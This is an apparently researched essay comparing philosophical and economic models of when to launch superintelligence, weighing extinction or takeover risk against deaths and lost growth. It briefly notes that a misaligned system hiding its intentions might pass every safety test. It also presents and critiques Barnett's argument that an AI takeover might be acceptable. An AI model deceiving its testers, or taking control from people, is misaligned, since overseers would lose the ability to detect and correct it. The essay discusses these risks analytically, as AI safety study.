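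All these figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Measurements supported that assumption when Ord wrote, but did not exclude alternatives. In some of these, there is no limit to how many galaxies people could reach, while in others the expansion eventually tears matter apart and leaves a civilisation much less time.

### Faster progress and an earlier end

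Bringing progress forward may not improve the future at all. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought, Ord imagines that science, technology, institutions and morals are all a year further along than they would have been. Whether this helps depends on what eventually ends humanity.

If humanity ends on a fixed date, for instance when the Sun burns out, advancing progress by a year replaces one year at today's quality of life with an extra year at the final, perhaps much higher, quality. But if humanity destroys itself with a technology it was bound to discover, advancing progress by a year also brings the end a year closer, so people lose a year at today's quality and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears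 one song fewer.

If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, faster progress gives a net gain of nine present-quality years if the end date is fixed, and a loss of one if the end comes earlier too. Faster progress therefore has a positive expected value if the chance of a fixed date is above 10%. Ord thinks defenders of progress have overlooked a question on which their case depends, but he does not argue that progress is bad.

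Delays have roughly the opposite effect. Postponing everything by a year is harmful if humanity's end date is fixed, but it can let humanity survive a year longer if its own inventions will end it. Ord adds that speed may still be good if moving ahead by a year also lets people avoid a year's worth of danger.

Most advocates of delay would hold back superintelligence while other research continues, an example of what Ord calls differential progress. They have to show that changing the order of inventions in this way is safer.

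### When waiting helps

Bostrom's exchange rate also counts against delays that increase existential risk. A pause might do this if it let less careful developers take the lead, or created an overhang that ended in a sudden jump. One extra percentage point of risk would do as much harm as a delay of ten million years. *Astronomical Waste* does not estimate how the danger from AI changes with time, so it cannot show whether a particular pause is worthwhile.

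Humanity could also go extinct during the delay. A typical species lasts about a million years, according to Ord, which suggests a natural extinction risk of around one in 10,000 per century. That is 5,000 times the share of reachable galaxies lost in a century, and human technology probably adds much more danger. For someone with a cosmic time horizon, this background risk is therefore a much better reason to hurry than the lost galaxies. Some economic models of growth include it explicitly.

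Finally, the delay has to be temporary, because a ban that permanently kept people from settling space or greatly improving their lives could itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. A pause that cut the risk of failure by five percentage points but had a 5% chance of becoming permanent in this way would gain roughly nothing. Bostrom's 2003 advice to "maximize safety" supports delay only when delay is safer.

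### Would AI successors count?

Matthew Barnett, who warned that governments might never end a pause, thinks the argument is wrong to treat an AI takeover much like an asteroid that kills everyone. The asteroid would leave nobody to settle the stars, but after a takeover the AI systems might settle them and live valuable lives there.

An impersonal utilitarian has no reason to prefer human happiness to equal happiness in a machine. For them, the long-term loss from an AI takeover is only the difference in value between a future run by humans and one run by AI. Barnett agrees that killing everyone now alive would be terrible, but he thinks many advocates of delay rely on a preference for the human species that their utilitarian arguments do not justify.

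*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) considers several moral views and finds that only concern for preserving the human species clearly favours a long delay. It accepts that a utilitarian could still defend such a delay by showing that AI successors would lack consciousness, suffer greatly or pursue worse goals than humans, but argues that people seldom supply evidence for these claims.

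Critics have answered him in several ways:

- Nobody knows whether AI systems will have experiences that matter morally. Soares has suggested that a misaligned superintelligence would probably leave the universe largely without conscious experience. Barnett replies that they might equally be more conscious than humans, and that commercial pressure will favour systems with complex preferences.
- Future humans will inherit much of our biology and culture, so they are more likely to value what we value. Barnett points out that people also shape AI systems, by training them on human writing.
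- Humans need not all be altruists to use the stars well. A reply to Barnett's 2024 post suggests that if a tenth of people cared about doing so, they could buy distant resources from others who cared mainly about status.
- People should study what AI systems actually value before letting them take over. If the successors turn out to be admirable, humans can hand over later.

The last reply is the most persuasive, because it holds even if Barnett is right about how little we know. Humans can create AI successors later if they keep control, but may never regain control once they lose it. A contributor to Forethought's newsletter takes a middle position, arguing that people should hand control to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics, since these would be more likely to answer moral questions correctly and avoid terrible mistakes.

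By the same arithmetic, Barnett's objection succeeds only if an AI-run future would be very nearly as good as a human-run one, or better. If it would be worth 90% as much, lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would be worth a delay of one million years instead of ten million. For a twenty-year delay that achieved this reduction to do more harm than good, the AI future would have to be at least 99.9998% as good as the human one. Barnett thinks it plausible that AI successors would do as well as humans or better, but he has not shown it.

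### If missing lives are not a loss

Other philosophers object to counting possible people at all. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes the event of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, the only bad things about extinction are the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct, because afterward nobody is left to be worse off.

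Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the lesser war, because only the war that kills everyone destroys the whole future. On the equivalence view, the last 1% of deaths matter just as the others do, and there is no further loss for the people who will never be born. The view also implies that human extinction would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result.

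Torres mostly accepts this view but still wants to prevent extinction, because killing more than eight billion people would be the worst catastrophe possible, and victims who knew that humanity was ending might suffer a special despair. But Bostrom's 10³⁸ missing lives would no longer count, so they could not justify a ten-million-year delay to reduce risk by one percentage point. We would instead compare the people a catastrophe would kill with those who would die or suffer during a delay.

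Some philosophers go further and think a universe without people would be better. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. If he is right, leaving the galaxy empty would not be a waste. But Benatar opposes killing people to bring this about, so his view doesn't support launching superintelligence recklessly.

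The equivalence view is uncomfortable too, because it gives no weight to the disappearance of art, science and friendship except where living people suffer from it. Many people feel that this leaves something out, and they can feel this without thinking that 10³⁸ lives matter 10³⁸ times as much as one.

Bostrom also considered the view that only people who exist whatever we do matter. If none of them could live long enough to benefit from space settlement, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He thought this loss comparable to those from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not outweigh every other cause.

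Bostrom then questioned the assumption that nobody alive would benefit. He argued that technological forecasts are so unreliable that it would be unwise to put the chance of someone alive benefiting below about 1%. Those who survived might live for billions of subjective years, with greatly expanded minds. Even a small chance of that could be enormously valuable, unless extra life and ability soon stop making people much better off. Money often has diminishing returns of this kind. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means.

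If the benefits keep growing, people now alive have far more to lose, whether to extinction or old age. In 2003, Bostrom did not settle how to balance these two dangers. He returned to the question in 2026 with a model of the best date to launch superintelligence.

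## People now alive: a model of the best launch date

In February 2026 Bostrom published a set of models that calculate the best date to launch superintelligence, given that an early launch is riskier than a later one. The models leave out future generations and what he calls arcane considerations, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He asks readers not to fixate on the exact numbers, because the models mainly illustrate how different assumptions change the answer.

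### Now or never

The simplest model considers only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. Bostrom compares the 40 years people now have left on average with the 1,400 they would have after a successful launch. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

If a launch has a failure risk of x, average life expectancy after it is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. So a launch with a 3% chance of success would raise life expectancy from 40 to 42 years.

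The limit falls sharply if the benefits are smaller. If a successful launch gave people 60 more years instead of 1,400, it would raise life expectancy only if the failure risk were below 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

Bostrom says it would be misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable on this basis. The calculation treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40, which few people would do with their own lives at stake. It also ignores the option of waiting until the launch is safer.

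### Choosing a date

The timing model has four inputs:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5%, which gives an average of 40 more years.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the failure risk if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which safety research lowers that risk. After t years the risk is p₀·exp(−rt), where exp means the number e raised to the power in brackets.

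If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Then r is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

A launch after t years gives people now alive the following expected years of life:

E(t) = (1 − exp(−m₀t))/m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀·exp(−rt))/m₁

The term before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. In the second term, exp(−m₀t) is the chance of surviving until launch day, and the bracket after it is the chance that the launch succeeds. Dividing by m₁ multiplies these chances by the 1,400 years that people live after a successful launch.

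The best date is the one where waiting a little longer no longer raises E(t). Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule, which is to launch as soon as the failure risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and solving for the time this takes gives

t* = (1/r) × ln(p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁))

If the risk is already below that level, the model says to launch immediately.

If the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, then under the rule people should launch when it reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years. If it starts at 95% and falls by only 1% a year, they should wait 31.4 years and launch at a risk of 69%. (Bostrom's table lists 14.3 years for this case, a mistake that a reader found by rerunning the model.) That launch would be more likely than not to kill everyone, but a 31% chance of living 1,400 years is worth about 430 years on average, far more than the 40 years that people would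 otherwise have.

Slower safety progress can shorten the best wait. If the 95% risk fell by only 0.1% a year, the best wait would be 17 years, because people would gain little from waiting longer. If the risk didn't fall at all, it would be best to launch at once. Very fast progress also shortens the wait. If the risk fell by 90% a year, two years would be enough.

Raising the figure of 1,400 years, which one reader called arbitrary, would barely change the best launch date. The reader claimed that a million years would make an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases, but under the formula, even if success made people immortal, the wait in the 50% example would only fall from 9.4 years to 9.1. Once life after the launch is much longer than life before it, nearly all that matters is the chance of reaching that longer life.

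### When the model recommends centuries

Discounting changes the answer much more. With a discount rate of ρ, people should launch when the failure risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). A rate of 3% a year lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait grows from 31 years to 93. If it starts at 95% and falls by only 0.1% a year, the wait grows from 17 years to 784.

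This happens because discounting removes most of the value of a very long life. At 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 years at full value, while the present 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch would therefore less than double what people already have. Launching would be better than never launching only at a risk of up to 44%, compared with 97% without discounting.

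Under the formula, the best wait without discounting can exceed 40 years only if the initial failure risk is above 97%. At a 3% discount rate, it can exceed 18 years only if that risk is above 44%. For the best wait to reach a century, safety progress must also be slower than about 0.15% a year if the risk starts at 50%, or 0.9% a year if it starts at 95%. If the risk is above the limit and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

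A wait of 784 years in this model differs from the long reflection because it does nothing for people now alive. At a constant death rate of 2.5%, about 25 of today's 8.2 billion people would still be living at the end of it, and in reality none would be. On the person-affecting view, such a wait is practically the same as deciding never to launch.

### What one percentage point is worth

The model also shows how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth to a person. Suppose the failure risk is 10%. Launching today would then give an average of 1,260 years of life, and lowering the risk by one percentage point would add 14. A year's delay would reduce the 1,260 years by 2.5%, or about 31.5, but people would live through the extra year first, so the net loss is about 30.5. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 14/30.5, or about 0.46, years of delay, which is about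 five and a half months.

The delay worth accepting for each percentage point of reduced risk grows with the risk, since people lose less by postponing a launch that would probably kill them. At a failure risk of 50%, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of ten months, and at 90% it is worth more than five years.

*Astronomical Waste* estimated that, for someone who counts all future people, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. That is more than 20 million times the delay that Bostrom's model justifies for the same reduction. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and still require very different reductions in risk before accepting a ten-year pause. For someone who counts all future people, the pause would only have to reduce the risk by about a millionth of a percentage point. In Bostrom's model, if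 the risk starts at 10%, even eliminating it would justify a delay of only 4.3 years.

The personal rate is probably too low for short delays. Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people die old. Only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. At that rate, one percentage point would be worth about a year and a half of delay. The death rate would then rise as the people now alive grew older. So a pause of a few years does less harm than the model suggests, although the harm is still substantial.

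### Better lives and the fear of loss

Bostrom then accounts for two things besides the number of years people live. One is the quality of life, which a superintelligence might greatly improve. The other is that people value extra years less when they already expect many. Few people, for example, would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately.

To represent this caution, he values x years of life (adjusted for quality and discounted) at x^(1−γ)/(1−γ). He takes γ = 0.26 from health economics studies. Doubling the years then makes a life about 1.67 times as good instead of twice as good, so a person would turn down the coin flip.

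The table shows how the best wait changes as he adds each assumption.

| Failure risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | 3% discount rate | Later life also twice as good | Caution added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
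| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years | 44.2 years | 46.3 years |
| 95% | 0.1% | 16.9 years | 784 years | 294 years | 294 years |

The better life after launch would be, the earlier the best launch date, but only up to a point. At a 3% discount rate, with risk falling by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 34%, because the added safety from waiting would outweigh the losses from discounting and from people dying in the meantime.

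Discounting can also shorten the best wait when life after the launch would be much better, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner. If that life is twice as good, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Adding caution lengthens most waits by a year or two, and some by several years, but it doesn't make the launch safe by ordinary standards. In the 50% example, people would still launch at a failure risk of 21%. If the risk started at 95% and fell by 1% a year, they would launch when it reached 60%.

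### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

All these versions assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that somebody could launch at any time. In reality nobody can launch superintelligence yet, and safety researchers have to work on weaker systems that may differ from the final one. Once AGI exists (Bostrom does not separate it sharply from superintelligence here), they can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with their work. He therefore expects a burst of safety progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns:

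- For the first 3.6 months, the failure risk falls at a rate of 70% a year.
- For the next year, it falls by 25%.
- For five years after that, it falls by 5% or 10% a year, depending on the scenario.
- From then on, it falls by 2% a year.

On these figures, the first 3.6 months with the real system would cut the risk by 30%, whereas five years of earlier research, at 5% a year, would cut it by only 23%. A short pause just before launch therefore looks attractive. If AGI is five years away, research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause is about nine months, and if it is 95%, five years.

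If people could also choose how soon AGI arrives, the best choice in the model would often be to hurry. Suppose AGI would normally take 20 years, with the same 5% yearly progress and a 50% risk today. The best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. But if AGI is five years away and the risk today is 80% or more, the best plan under the same assumptions is to let those five years pass and then wait at least two more.

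The lengths of these pauses come mostly from the model's assumptions. The best pause is often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumes safety progress will slow down. Nobody has observed an early burst of safety progress with a superintelligence, so it is unknown whether one would last three months or three years. Bostrom has good reasons to expect a burst, but the model can't be used to confirm that it will happen or to estimate its size.

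The plan also assumes that the only downside of hurrying is the safety research that people skip on the way. But a rushed project might also build a worse system, or its leaders might refuse to stop when the time came. The model includes no AI catastrophe before launch, although a powerful system could do harm while researchers were still studying it.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines this last problem in a model of an AI company that pauses to do safety research. A longer pause makes later development safer but also exposes people for longer to the system the company already has. If the company pauses later, once it has a more advanced system, its research may be more productive and apply better to later systems, but it will have gone through the earlier stages with less protection. A late pause is therefore better only if those earlier stages are not too dangerous.

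Bostrom also considers more general dangers around the time AGI becomes possible, such as new biological weapons or a major war. If they doubled the ordinary death rate, the best pause would be shorter. In the scenario where AGI is five years away, it would fall from five years to 1.3 years for a system with an initial risk of 95%.

### Deciding after a test

A fixed date makes little sense if people learn more about the system while they wait. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests. At first nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its failure risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, each equally likely. Researchers run a test each time their work cuts the risk by another 20% in relative terms. A system with a 30% risk at that moment has a 30% chance of failing the test.

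If AGI were available today, the average risk across the seven possibilities would be 50%. By the first test, safety work would have reduced this to 40%. A pass would lower the estimate to 24%, and a fail would raise it to 64%. The decision-maker would then launch or keep waiting, depending on how the later tests went.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the pause. With AGI five years away and 5% yearly progress before and after the burst, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. With AGI available today and 10% progress after the burst, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15% to 17%. People are still better off, because they launch sooner when the system seems safe and wait longer when it doesn't.

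These tests are weak and cannot reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Even so, they may be better than any that real researchers would have. In the model, a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail, but a real system that hid its intentions might pass every time. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if those in charge are willing to act on the results.

### Who gains from speed

The best launch date depends on how long a person has left to live, so people's interests conflict. If the risk of failure starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the basic timing formula puts the best date for someone with ten years left about four months away, when the risk is 48%. For someone with 60 years left, the best date is almost 13 years away, when the risk is 13%.

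Illness has the same effect as age, and people whose lives are hard now have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor should usually want superintelligence sooner than the healthy and comfortable. He also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Prioritarians would give more weight to the groups that benefit from speed, so they would choose an earlier date.

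People in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, and so less time to wait. Their populations are younger, but their shorter lifespans more than offset this.

A prioritarian could reach the opposite answer by holding that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. The young would then have the strongest claim, and a risky launch might stop them reaching 70. Bostrom thinks people who hold this view mistake the effects of illness and loneliness in old age for the effects of age itself. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month.

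The argument that the poor gain most also depends on them getting the treatments. One reader imagined that only the roughly 3,000 billionaires would live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise from 40 years to about 40.0005, which would justify a failure risk of only about one in 80,000. Bostrom leaves out most questions about who would share the benefits, although they could change the answer more than the discount rate does.

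Another difficulty is political. The people who control the launch may always be middle-aged and healthy, so waiting suits them. When the chosen date arrives, their successors may be in the same position and postpone it again. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one company or an international body controlled the technology.

### What people care about besides themselves

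Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected there that, besides long and pleasant lives, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought the calculation treated the patient's wishes as irrelevant, as if a utilitarian planner should decide when to operate.

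Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his complete view either. He gives it some weight alongside other ethical theories, in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to work out what each one implies. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He added that AI might also help people understand the world better.

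The point about parents and children is reasonable, but it does not account for the wish for humanity to continue, and hardly anybody has an opposite wish that would cancel it out. Bostrom accepted that accounting for this wish would need an analysis of the risk to humanity as a whole, which he had set aside for possible later work.

Even a modest concern for future generations moves the best launch date back by years. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the failure risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, a purely self-interested person would launch after eight months, at a risk of about 19%, and expect to live 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up the 10% would wait 11 years, until the risk was about 6%, and still expect to live 1,008 years. In every case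 the reader tried, the launch moved back by at least four years.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the view itself. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. By this reasoning, in the go/no-go case, a medieval ruler should have made everyone drink a potion that had a 3% chance of giving them all 1,400 years of life and a 97% chance of killing them all.

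Bostrom replied that governments usually act on an even narrower view, spending far more on their present citizens than on people in future millennia and caring relatively little about foreigners. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. He thought almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive could live happily until they died.

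Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people who were asked about extinction in a simple way did not find it uniquely bad. But someone can think extinction is no worse than other huge disasters and still strongly want to prevent it. Habryka's argument is convincing against using the person-affecting view alone, but weaker against giving that view some weight, which is all Bostrom says he wants to do.

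### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom allows the failure risk to be read as the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader pointed out that a 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Most people would find the plan monstrous. The reader argued that anyone who cares at all about the future should think the gamble is even worse, because the plan would leave survivors who could rebuild.

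Bostrom answered that he had meant only to show what happens to life expectancy, and that his later models include factors the simple one leaves out. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. The plan would also leave people with extremely unequal lives, which many think is bad in itself.

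The reader replied that the later models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best launch date in the basic timing model comes when the risk has fallen to 32%. The equivalent plan would kill about a third of humanity so that everyone else could live for centuries.

Deliberately killing people is morally different from exposing everyone to a shared risk. We let people drive even though we know some will die on the roads. But drivers mostly choose to drive, and a launch would endanger people who never agreed to it. Still, the comparison with deliberate killing shows that a higher average lifespan is not enough to justify a launch.

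### Failures that are worse or better than death

In the models, death is the worst possible result. A reader writing as cousin_it argued that a launch could lead to outcomes people would find much worse, such as inescapable servitude. This could happen if a few powerful people got an AI to obey them and used it to rule everyone else forever. Others replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did all work better. Cousin_it thought some rulers would still want to dominate people just for the sake of it.

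In the go/no-go case, if every failure were as bad as 1,400 years of good life are good, the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97% to 49%. If only one failure in ten were that bad, the limit would be 88%. Nobody knows the right proportion, but ignoring such outcomes makes an early launch look better than it should.

Bostrom points out an omission that has the opposite effect. A misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the chance of death could be lower than the chance of misalignment. He says that under the assumptions of the simple case, people might even gain on average from a superintelligence certain to be misaligned. Whether they would depends on how survivors would live, which the models do not describe.

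### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, although surgeons normally need it from a patient and superintelligence would put everybody at risk. Häggström does not ask for unanimous agreement, since that would amount to a ban, but he thinks anyone who wants to launch superintelligence should first have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

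Häggström doubts that they would get it. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but if he is right, launching at a 20% risk for people's own good would be a kind of paternalism that few would want.

He also worries that Bostrom can answer any criticism by saying he was only working out the consequences of one view, while readers of the paper conclude that faster is better. Kulveit had the same worry, and Bostrom conceded that it was plausible. The paper says that its analysis does not support any particular policy, partly because a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

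Bostrom's reply to Kulveit is relevant to consent. A doctor can explain which treatment offers the longest life and still leave the decision to the patient. Similarly, the models could help people decide whether to agree to a launch, but they cannot show that anyone has agreed. A company that launched because its calculations favoured it would be acting without people's consent.

### A safer world could wait

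The case for speed depends heavily on how dangerous ordinary life is. Some readers suggested cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would make a longer wait better for people now alive. He wrote that if people could become safe both individually and as a civilisation, their interests would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

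The timing formula gives the same result. If people could already expect to live another 400 years, and the failure risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would be 32 years instead of nine. By then, the risk would have fallen below 2%.

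## Economic models of growth, danger and waiting

Bostrom's timing model weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against deaths from ageing and disease. Other models include different drawbacks of waiting, such as the chance that humanity destroys itself in some other way, or the income people go without.

### When only humanity's survival counts

In Damon Binder's 2021 model, the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives and reaches its full potential. He assumes that an aligned superintelligence would achieve this and that a misaligned one would cause extinction. The model gives no weight to ordinary deaths, so the only downside of waiting is the background risk that something else ends humanity first.

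If the background risk is b a year, and a launch after t years would succeed with probability p(t), humanity's overall chance of success is exp(−bt) × p(t). Waiting helps as long as p(t) grows at a proportional rate higher than b. For example, if a year's work would raise p(t) from 80% to 81%, a proportional gain of 1.25%, waiting that year is worthwhile unless the background risk is above about 1.2%.

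If the failure risk falls at a steady rate r, people should launch when the risk reaches b/(b + r). The table applies this rule to a failure risk that is 50% today.

| Background risk per year | Best wait if failure risk falls by 10% a year | Failure risk at launch | Best wait if failure risk falls by 1% a year | Failure risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 59 years | 0.09% | 391 years | 1% |
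| 0.1% | 38 years | 0.9% | 170 years | 9% |
| 1% | 17 years | 8.7% | Launch now | 50% |

With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in Binder's model is 38 years. Bostrom's basic model gives 9.4 years for the same starting risk and progress. The formulas are almost identical, but the answers differ because Bostrom counts each person's chance of dying, while Binder counts only humanity's.

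The table also shows that someone who wants to wait 170 years must believe that safety progress will be slow but will not stop, and that other threats to humanity will stay small throughout. If those threats are ten times larger, the same person should launch at once, despite a 50% risk. If the background risk never falls towards zero, humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous that is, because a constant risk is certain to end in extinction.

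A government that fears for its own survival may accept more danger than humanity should. If it puts its yearly chance of destruction at 1%, and safety improves by 10% a year, it will launch superintelligence at a failure risk of 8.7%, although the best level for humanity might be 0.9%. Binder points out that publishing a safety technique could backfire by making a launch just safe enough for that government but still far too dangerous for everyone else.

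### Trading growth for a risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that makes them richer but might kill them all. In the simplest version, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. When people switch it off, growth and danger both stop.

The answer depends on how much people value their lives relative to their consumption. In the United States, the usual estimates put a year of life at around $250,000, about six times the average person's yearly consumption. At a 1% yearly risk, the expected loss from running the AI for one more year is 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, for every year people would otherwise have lived. The gain is 10%, so they should run it. At a 2% yearly risk, the expected loss would be 12% and they should never start.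 The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year.

As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. At a 1% risk, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly the benefit of additional consumption shrinks as people get richer. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. At a curvature of 2, well-being has a ceiling, and on Jones's figures even infinite wealth would make life only about a sixth better than the average American's life today.

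| Curvature | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The same formula gives about eight years and an 8% risk at a curvature of 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics. But economists estimate curvature from people's behavior at ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed how people value life after a 55-fold rise in consumption.

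People with different incomes would also choose differently. At a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept less than 0.8%.

#### Longer lives

Jones also considers a one-time decision about whether to adopt AI, in which any extinction happens immediately. At a curvature of 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9%. Instant infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1%. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life raises the limit so much because additional consumption is worth less and less to people, while in this model a second century of life is worth nearly as much as the first, apart from discounting.

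Jones finds that the effect of concern for future generations depends on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings only wealth, discounting the future less lowers the limit for infinite wealth from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people would benefit from longer lives too.

That result depends on longer lives permanently increasing the population. If resources limit how many people can live at once, longer lives mean fewer births, and much of the gain disappears on the impersonal view. The 29% limit is also far too high for anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths, a distinction Jones leaves out.

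#### Growth without AI, and a six-month pause

Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* improves the alternative to AI by letting the economy grow at 2% a year when the AI is off. In the case with a curvature close to 1, this growth cuts the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another case, it makes running the AI at all a mistake.

Houlden then asks whether people should pause for six months before running an AI that would bring 30% growth, if the pause would lower the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. A pause is worthwhile only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction. In the best case, it adds 3.27% to the value of the future. When a pause isn't worthwhile, it lowers that value by around 0.4%. With high curvature, people would run the AI only briefly anyway, so they gain less from making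 each year safer.

The calculations for longer pauses are less reliable. A correction in August 2025 showed that a coding error had made Houlden's original results favour no pause in some cases where a pause was worthwhile.

### Hurrying through a dangerous period

Jones assumes that people are safe once they switch the AI off. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reject that assumption in the 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. They argue that if any dangerous technology already exists, stopping technological progress is dangerous too.

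Their argument begins with what they call state risk, a danger that lasts as long as the world remains at a given level of technology. Suppose humanity must pass through a period in which the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year. If the period lasts a century, the total risk is 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk is 4.9%. If technology stopped advancing halfway through, humanity would remain exposed indefinitely.

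Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) by imagining a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than it is today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

Speed helps only if the danger eventually passes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think it might, because poor societies accept dangerous technologies for the sake of consumption, while richer ones can afford to restrict them. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve proposed for pollution. In their main model, long-term survival is possible only if the curvature of utility is above 1, since otherwise people never become willing to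 give up enough consumption for safety.

The assumption that people will soon have enough wealth makes Jones cautious about AI, but it gives Trammell and Aschenbrenner a reason to want faster growth. If so, people should not risk their lives for more wealth, but they should also be glad to reach that point early.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's worked example, the gain from speed is small. The yearly risk is 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump required launching superintelligence, an additional 1.1% risk of failure would cancel the gain. The example can't be used to predict when the danger will peak, because they chose some of the inputs to put the peak about 25 years away.

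#### When speed adds danger

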